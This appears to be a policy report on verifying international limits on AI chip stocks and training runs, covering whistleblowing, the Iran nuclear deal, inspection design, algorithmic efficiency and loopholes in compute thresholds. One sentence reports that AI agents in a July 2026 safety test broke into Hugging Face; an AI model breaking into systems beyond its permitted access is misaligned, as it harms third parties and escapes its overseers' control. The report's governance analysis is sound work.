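Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers. Tampering with security hardware also takes people. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and the factory tests for anomalies.

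If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a secret, the chance that they would all keep it would be about 6 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be 75 percent. Nobody has measured the real chance, and the contributor lists show only how large these projects are. Team members also don't decide independently. If a government has threatened all their families, adding people may hardly raise the chance that one of them talks.

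Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers by sending all the relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspecting side controls, so that a visit doesn't single out anyone with something to report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards modelled on an American financial regulator's programme. That programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the regulator collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

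Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that such measures would work against a determined state. Such a state could keep the violation secret from everyone on the visiting list, choose loyal staff for the secret work, or threaten people privately. Inspectors have no practical way to rule out any of these tactics. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that whistleblowing can help in relatively open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects. That seems the safer assumption for an agreement between rival powers, though a company cheating without its government's help would run a much greater risk of being reported by its own staff.

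Automation may reduce the number of accomplices a violator needs. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. This would probably weaken whistleblowing more for the run cap than for the stock ceiling, because a hidden run on declared chips might then need only a few engineers, while a hidden building full of chips would still need builders, electricians and suppliers.

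### Iran's two uranium limits

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers also limited both a stock and an activity. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. IAEA inspectors checked both limits, and Iran kept to them for more than three years.

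The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing the stock limit, and that it would drop the enrichment limit 60 days later unless the remaining parties gave it relief. Both limits had held for years, but they failed within a week of each other. The IAEA verified on 1 July 2019 that the stock had reached 205 kilograms of uranium, and on 8 July that enrichment had passed 3.67 percent. In August it reported enrichment of up to 4.5 percent.

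The inspectors found each Iranian breach almost at once, and a second inspectorate would have found the same thing. The common cause of the breaches was a political decision that Iran had announced in stages, not a failure of inspection.

In 2016, Iran twice went slightly over a separate limit of 130 tonnes on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, but stayed within both uranium limits. These small overruns affected only one rule, unlike the later political decision, which affected several. One agreement is too little evidence to estimate how often either happens.

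Iran also weakened the monitoring when it stopped applying the deal's extra inspection measures in February 2021 and removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022. Inspectors had used the same access to check several limits, so they lost information about all of them at once.

The comparison with chips fails in two important ways. Iran broke its nuclear limits openly to put pressure on other governments, so its case is evidence about withdrawal rather than secret cheating. Iran could also enrich more uranium at home, whereas most countries cannot make frontier chips. A state leaving an AI agreement might therefore break the cap on training runs within days but need much longer to exceed its chip stock ceiling, unless it had its own chip factories or a hidden stockpile.

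Chips are also more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than like the uranium itself. The deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant, and the August 2019 report found that Iran was still within that limit. The limit most like a chip ceiling therefore outlasted the two uranium limits, at least for a while.

Exceeding a training cap would also be harder to reverse. Uranium at 4.5 percent is far from weapons grade, and Iran could have diluted the excess or shipped it abroad, which left diplomats some room to repair the deal. A trained model takes seconds to copy, so inspectors could not be sure they had recovered every copy.

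### Separating the checkers

Better inspection arrangements could make secret cheating harder, though none could have prevented Iran's decision. The simplest is to have one inspectorate count chips and another check workloads, with separate staff, budgets and chains of command. Each should file its findings before seeing the other's, so that a mistake or a lie in one report does not influence the other. Neither should rely only on the operator's records, and the workload inspectorate should be able to visit sites that the chip inspectorate has not listed.

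**Checks by rival states** are the best defence against a government that controls its own officials. Neither American nor Chinese inspectors have much reason to cover up the other country's violations. Baker and colleagues note that a host may trust a neutral body more not to steal its secrets, but that it lacks the intelligence services of a major power. Using both rival and neutral inspectors would cover more cases, including a secret agreement between the United States and China to overlook each other's breaches.

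A treaty can protect this kind of checking. Scher points out that nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START barred each party from interfering with outside monitoring by the other, such as satellite surveillance. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has used that right, so an AI agreement might do better to make some surprise visits routine than to wait for one government to accuse another.

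Rotating inspectors makes them harder to bribe or befriend. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors who stay at one site learn what normal operation looks like, but an evader also has time to get to know them. Moving inspectors every year or two, with overlapping terms, would still preserve some of that local knowledge. Cankaya suggests the host should insist on inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another, because the host also has secrets to protect.

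A similar rule could apply inside companies. Scher proposes that AI developers regularly submit compliance statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions. This would help only if the inspectors chose the signatories, since a manager hiding something would choose people who knew nothing about it.

For hardware, Cankaya recommends that two rival states each use their own devices and compare the results, instead of continuing to search for a chip that both can trust. Inside a data centre, the inspecting state's network tap would turn the traffic into short digital fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the content. A splitter in the fibre-optic cable would send the same fingerprints to both sides, and the data centre's owner would recalculate them to check that the tap was not leaking secrets. The tap would consist of several simple devices from different supply chains,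 so an evader would have to compromise all of them and make their false outputs match.

Different suppliers can still make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did when they worked separately from the same specification. An evader could also rehearse an attack on copies of the equipment indefinitely. Cankaya replies that a state cheating in secret has to succeed every time, because a single detected attempt would expose it.

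Better taps protect the cap on training runs but do not help find missing chips. To enforce the limit on chip stocks, inspectors could compare each chip's signed location with serial numbers they had read themselves and with footage from another manufacturer's cameras. A stolen key alone would then not be enough to move a chip unnoticed.

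## How algorithmic efficiency weakens both controls

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency weaken the stock ceiling and the run cap together. Developers keep finding better methods, so a given level of capability takes less and less compute to reach. Even if inspectors could verify perfectly that a state stayed within both limits, the same chips and the same amount of training could produce a more capable model the next year.

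Once the compute needed for a dangerous model falls below the run cap, a developer can train one without anyone breaking a rule (route D). Better training methods also help people who do break rules, because the cluster they need for a secret run shrinks by the same factor. Splitting the inspectors into separate teams does not address this common cause, since neither team has made a mistake.

### How long a cap lasts

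Suppose that a model at the danger level takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and that the cap is 10²⁴, which leaves a margin of 100. If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, the margin lasts

t = log(D / K) / log(g)

years, where D is the compute a dangerous model needs today, K is the cap, and g is the yearly factor. The values of D and K here are invented, while the rates in the table cover most of the published estimates.

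| What becomes possible | Compute needed by then | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 20-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal run produces a dangerous model | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 chips can train one in a year | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.6 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| One chip can train one in a year | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 8.2 years | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

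The second row matters because 16 H100-equivalents is the largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep undeclared.

Algorithmic progress eventually makes a legal training run large enough to produce the dangerous model, so the cap fails. By then, the hidden cluster needed to train that model in a year has shrunk from about 7,900 chips to 79. The larger cluster draws about 8 megawatts, close to the size that satellites can detect, while the smaller one would fit in a shipping container. The limit on chip stocks also delays a state less after it openly withdraws. A state with 10,000 chips would need 290 days to train the dangerous model at the start, but three days by the time the cap fails.

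An error in the starting point changes the results less than an error in the rate. The times in the first row would halve if the danger level were really 10²⁵ FLOP, but they differ almost fourfold between the lowest and highest rates.

### Estimates of the rate

The longest record comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, falling 2.8-fold each year and 22,000-fold over the whole period. The data end before reasoning models arrived and exclude later stages of training, so these rates are best treated as historical, not current.

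Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered newer models and a wider range of abilities. They used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. The difficulty is that newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so the researchers had to separate the two. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

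where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used a single set of methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

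That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the best scores, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of a widely used capability index. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which one critic called a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1,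 had driven the result, but withdrew that objection after removing both left the median at 16 and cut the average only to 44. Newer models may also be better tuned to the tests, which would inflate the apparent progress. The paper's best guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold, but the low end, from the 2024 paper, and the high end, the MIRI average, measure different things. MIRI's figure is the rate at which later developers reproduce something a model can already do. They can train on the stronger model's outputs and copy published methods, and they know the goal is reachable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for developers with little compute to keep pace, and two of them require a richer rival to copy.

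While an agreement is working, nobody has a model above the danger level to copy, so the slower estimates, from about 3-fold to 9-fold, are probably a better guide to how long the cap lasts. If anyone did train a dangerous model, the faster rate would apply and other evaders could follow with much smaller clusters, which makes preventing the first such model more important than preventing later ones.

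### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

All these estimates assume that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They switched off improvements made between 2017 and 2023 to see how much each had contributed. They also compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced.

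The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold even for an early transformer. Most other improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and their gains did not grow with scale. At the smallest scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 paper. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also found modest gains in small runs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year.

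If this pattern holds, the erosion should slow as the compute requirement falls, because the methods that depend on scale stop helping. In a hypothetical case where the requirement falls sixfold a year until it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP and threefold a year after that, the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts 3.4 years instead of 2.6. But the evidence for the pattern at these sizes is thin. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than the biggest run by Patel and Han.

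The table applies each estimate to the example.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP stops protecting |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| The 2024 paper | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.6 years (never to 1.2 years) |
| MIRI's best guess | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.5 years (6.6 years to 10 months) |

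Progress may also have sped up since researchers collected most of these data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index have grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The evaluation group METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, estimated in November 2026 that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says. If efficiency alone improved at double speed, a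 6-fold yearly fall would become 36-fold, and the cap in the example would last 1.3 years.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies usually keep their training compute secret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally guessed too high, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Any efficiency estimate based on those guesses has the same error.

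The disclosure gives no yearly rate, but it can be used to check the proposed caps. All of those models used at most a tenth of the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, so that limit would have allowed them. McCandlish added that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss strong models. In July 2026, AI agents in a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation.

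In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure refers to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. Nesov gives the example of Claude Fable 5. If it took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. These figures are one person's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still be far too low to train a model like that, but a cap of 10²⁷ would allow it.

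### Longer reasoning in place of more training

A developer can also make a trained model more capable by giving it more time on each problem. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra compute every time someone uses them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In the example, that change would cut the margin from 100 to 10.

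Anthropic's figures show gains of this kind. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested the models under different conditions.

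A cap on training runs covers reinforcement learning if it counts every stage of training, but it does not cover the compute a finished model uses for reasoning. A limit on chip stocks restricts both. Barnett argues that a model that became dangerous only with a very large amount of reasoning would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

The ceiling limits how many copies of a dangerous model can work at once and how long each can think, but it cannot keep the model from running. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or even 100,000 chips may run on only a few. If one copy needed eight chips, an owner could run 10,000 copies on 80,000 chips or 100 copies on 800. The ceiling therefore matters most if the danger comes from many copies working together.

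### Research needs chips too

Researchers usually find better methods by running experiments. A run cap limits the size of each experiment but not the number. Under the earlier assumptions, the owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 1,260 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year without exceeding the cap, or about 126,000 runs of 10²² FLOP, the size at which the draft by Scher and colleagues begins to require permission. A ceiling of 1,000 chips would cut these figures to about 13 and 1,260.

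A limit on AI chip stocks might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens both controls. How much it would slow that progress depends on whether research is short of chips or ideas, and the evidence on this is mixed.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools speed up engineering work by a factor of about 1.6 but overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, partly because experiments still need compute. This suggests that chips matter. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods useful only at large scale look unimpressive in small tests. Researchers without large clusters might never notice them, so limits on compute could slow the discovery of such methods as well as their use.

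Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this would slow progress on a fixed stock of chips but expects the effect to be small. His argument rests on a guess that companies measure progress by comparing methods every few months. Their compute would hardly grow between measurements, so growing scale could explain little of the gain they see. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

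Judging by past advances, a ceiling would also have to be extremely low to stop research. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations in one catalogue of pretraining advances. The number of innovations is a poor measure of their importance, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they reconstructed (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes. But one of those was the transformer, and its inventors trained the original version in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips.

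A company under a ceiling on its chips can also choose which work to cut. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that uses 64 percent of its compute to make its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. That company could lose a third of its chips and keep all its capabilities research by giving up nearly all its other work. Larsen and Dean therefore propose limiting capabilities research directly. They estimate that capping it at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. Companies would log every job, classify it as capabilities work or not, and let an auditor check the totals. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities work is hard to distinguish from other work.

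### A delayed training run

In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks but continue its research, a small case of limiting training alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, although Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

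Lifland's group expected a larger effect from a second measure, under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The waiting period has an advantage in this comparison because it applies to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Both results come from the same forecasting model, which is built on the assumption that research drives progress, so they are not independent evidence for that assumption.

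A permanent cap would also do more than a six-week delay, since it would keep developers from ever using their best methods at full scale. Even so, the estimate suggests that if research below the cap continues at full speed, the cap may postpone a dangerous model by much less time than its size implies.

### Faster chips and the unit of the ceiling

Hardware progress weakens a stock ceiling only if the treaty counts chips. Suppose the limit is 10,000 chips and a new generation runs twice as fast. An owner who replaces every chip doubles their computing power without exceeding the limit. A ceiling in H100-equivalents, a measure of FLOP per second, would allow only 5,000 of the new chips.

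Neither a limit on chip stocks nor a cap on training runs protects against better training methods. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a stock limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 1,670 after one year and 280 after two to keep breakout time constant.

Some improvements weaken the ceiling but not the cap. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which shortens training without changing the number of operations. A hidden cluster would finish sooner, but the run's FLOP count under the cap would stay the same. Better ways to train across distant sites also help an evader use small clusters, but they don't reduce the total FLOP.

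### Thresholds that fall on a schedule

Negotiators could offset this erosion by writing a yearly cut in the cap into the treaty. If the cut were sixfold, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. The margin of 100 would last as long as compute needs fell at the same rate.

Something similar has begun in domestic regulation, where thresholds trigger duties rather than bans. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

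A fixed schedule for lowering the cap will almost certainly be wrong, because nobody knows how fast compute needs will fall. If the cap fell sixfold a year while needs fell 60-fold, needs would drop to the level of the cap after two years. If needs fell only threefold a year, the cap would double in strictness each year relative to what safety required, and would soon prohibit harmless work. A government that wanted to train useful models would then have good reason to demand a pause in the schedule.

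To keep the same margin against small clusters, the hardware limit of 16 undeclared H100-equivalents would also have to fall, to below three after a year and below one after about 19 months. Inspectors would then have to track single chips, including many in universities and small firms. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

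Governments could instead adjust the cap to measured progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that governments learn to measure frontier capabilities and use the results to adjust rules on how companies allocate compute. Ho and colleagues' statistical method could act as an alarm. In simulations, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms 38 percent of the time on average. That error rate is acceptable if an alarm starts an investigation, but much less so if it automatically makes a company's next model illegal.

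OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss is a good research tool but does not reflect reinforcement learning. A developer held to a limit on loss could do more reinforcement learning instead. Direct tests of capability avoid this problem, but inspectors need at least a partly trained model to run them.

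That timing is the main reason for keeping a compute threshold at all. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that regulators can measure compute early and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend using compute to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. An imperfect threshold does less harm in that role than as the only barrier to a dangerous model.

### Restricting research

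The other remedy is to slow the search for better methods. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. If such rules halved the pace of progress, so that a sixfold fall took two years, the cap in the example would last 5.1 years instead of 2.6.

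Restrictions have to start early because nobody can make researchers forget a method. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and a failure of the research rules as difficult to reverse. Few people can currently advance the frontier, which helps enforcement because others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme.

Ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. Researchers could move to a country that refuses interviews, and a state might keep inspectors out of classified laboratories even if it had nothing to hide. Rules against new model designs could miss much of the progress. In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data contributed about three times as much as better models. Collecting and filtering text is ordinary work in many companies.

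Restrictions would also have drawbacks. The American think tank IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new treatments for disease. It proposes acting only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, and then moving chips and staff to other work, such as building new applications. This would do less harm than a ban, but it might come too late, since evaders could still use any methods found before the threshold was crossed.

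Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China slow down together, instead makes new methods public. According to backslashN's summary, the reasoning is that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Publication keeps either side from gaining a secret lead, but it also gives every covert project the latest methods. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

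Automating AI research would make the ceiling on chip stocks matter more than the cap on training runs. Interviews and travel rules can restrain human researchers, but Barnett warns that they would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Those systems need chips to run, so a stock ceiling would limit how many could work at once, whereas a run cap would not. Inspectors could in principle use Larsen and Dean's compute logs to count how many were working on capabilities, though only on chips they knew about.

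## Rules that leave gaps between the two controls

A limit on chip stocks and a cap on training runs can both work as written and still miss the same training run because neither applies to it. Better inspection doesn't close such a gap, since nobody has hidden anything or made a mistake. An evader who adapts to the rules would look for such a gap before trying to fool an inspector.

Drafters can search for gaps before an agreement takes effect by comparing the two rules' units, the chips covered, the responsible party, the territory, the exemptions and the dates of revision. Wherever the rules differ or share an exemption, the drafters describe an activity that falls outside both and calculate the largest model someone could train that way. The gap matters if that model could exceed the danger level.

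### Executive Order 14110

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 paired a rule about training with a rule about hardware. It required companies to report very large training runs, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Both rules set reporting thresholds, so a company could legally exceed either one as long as it told the government.

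| What to compare | Rule for models | Rule for clusters | Activity outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | More than 10²⁶ operations in total, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁰ operations per second | A run just under 10²⁶ on a cluster just under 10²⁰ |
| Chips covered | Any | Chips in one data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second | A run just under 10²⁶ on several separate sites, whatever their combined speed |
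| Responsible party | The company developing the model | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | A run by a foreign customer on a rented cluster below the threshold |
| Territory | US persons, under a draft regulation of 2024 | The same | A foreign company's run on its own chips abroad |
| Exemptions | Only companies have to report | Companies, individuals and other organisations have to report | Possibly a government agency's own run on a smaller cluster |
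| Revision | Commerce Department updates the figure as needed | The same | Runs that become dangerous before the department acts |

At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster just under the reporting threshold would do about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. An American company that did this would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The government would have had no hardware record to compare with the company's account.

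The gap was wider for foreign customers. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their chips. Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the full definition in the table. A foreign customer could have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations in about a month on a cluster slightly too small to meet that definition, and the cloud company would not have had to report it. Under the 2024 draft, a developer based abroad would not have had to report it either.

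The networking condition also meant that an owner of two data centres, each capable of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would have reported neither, although their combined capacity exceeded the cluster threshold. Ordinary developers already train models across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5.

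The Commerce Department's draft regulation (Federal Register, 2024) closed some of these gaps and opened others. It dropped the requirement that the chips share a data centre, but it raised the required link speed to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster with 200-gigabit links would no longer have counted. It defined training to include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). But it applied the threshold to a "training run" instead of a model, which left it unclear whether to add together two runs on one model.

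The draft would also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and would exclude sparsity, a shortcut that skips some zeros and can double the advertised figure, from a chip's rated speed. Neither text specified how many bits each number has, so 10²⁰ operations per second could mean about 100,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers or 50,000 on 8-bit ones.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models in use.

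President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed both thresholds at once, a common cause of failure that comparing their wording would not have revealed. If Congress had put one of them in a statute, the president could not have removed both on his own.

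### Thresholds in current laws

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. None of their laws sets a threshold for hardware or caps training, so a developer that meets the duties may train a model of any size.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
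| Main duties | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Compute counted | Pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning | The original run and later modifications | The same as California |
| Takes effect | Full enforcement powers from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
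| Revision | Possible, but with no automatic formula | Yearly recommendations from 2027 | Yearly recommendations from 2028 |

California and New York require the safety framework only from developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York originally also prohibited large developers from deploying, though not from training, a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that prohibition in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

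A federal order of June 2026 classifies models by capability instead of compute. Agencies are to design a classified set of tests, and the National Security Agency will decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the resulting oversight as voluntary. Such tests could catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach the thresholds in the table. But because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot compare them with a FLOP threshold to see where the two leave a gap.

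### Training spread over unregistered clusters

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only clusters too small to require registration. The simulations extrapolate well beyond anything researchers have tested, so the conclusion is least certain for the largest runs. A limit on chip stocks that counted every chip would still apply, because spreading a run across small clusters does not reduce the compute it needs.

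Rahman rates six possible countermeasures by their effect on evaders and their burden on everyone else. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
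| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The memory limit corrects a weakness in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which bases registration of clusters on speed alone. Chips also need memory to hold a model while they train it, and some have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By the paper's estimate, an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. Each extra site adds deliveries, leases and staff that someone could notice.

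A typical eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes of memory and would stay below the limit, as would ordinary research workstations. The limit would most affect laboratories with larger groups of older chips that have plenty of memory. These laboratories would have to register even though their clusters are slow.

Purchase records are most useful against private companies, since a state that controls its own banks and procurement offices could keep its records closed. Large runs need a lot of expensive hardware, however widely a developer spreads it. Auditors could look for split purchases, much as banks look for split deposits, and compare what an organisation and its affiliates bought with the computing they declared. Rahman suggests auditing only organisations under suspicion, which limits the intrusion but means investigators need a clue before they can start.

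A chip register helps against spread-out training, which is less efficient and so needs more chips in total. If the register tracked most of the world's chips, too few untracked chips would remain for a large run, and many tracked chips ceasing to report at once would be a warning. But many existing chips lack the features needed for location checks, and this would remain a problem until those chips wore out. The register is also a weak point that both controls share, so relying on it here does little to make them independent.

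Inspectors who find one site may learn where the others are. They would then need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods can continue after losing part of the hardware. Barnett adds that governments could lower the cluster size that triggers monitoring, but they would then have to track many more small owners.

### Successive runs and modified models

If a threshold applies to each run separately, a developer can stop just short of it and start again. Two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one model would both be legal under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, although together they would use 1.2 × 10²⁶. California's law deals with this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original total, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted the same definition.

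The definition of the responsible party may undo part of this repair. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another buys it and adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model appears to qualify as a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Read literally, that definition covers neither company. The law combines the revenue of companies under common control but does not expressly combine their compute. A court might read the definition more broadly.

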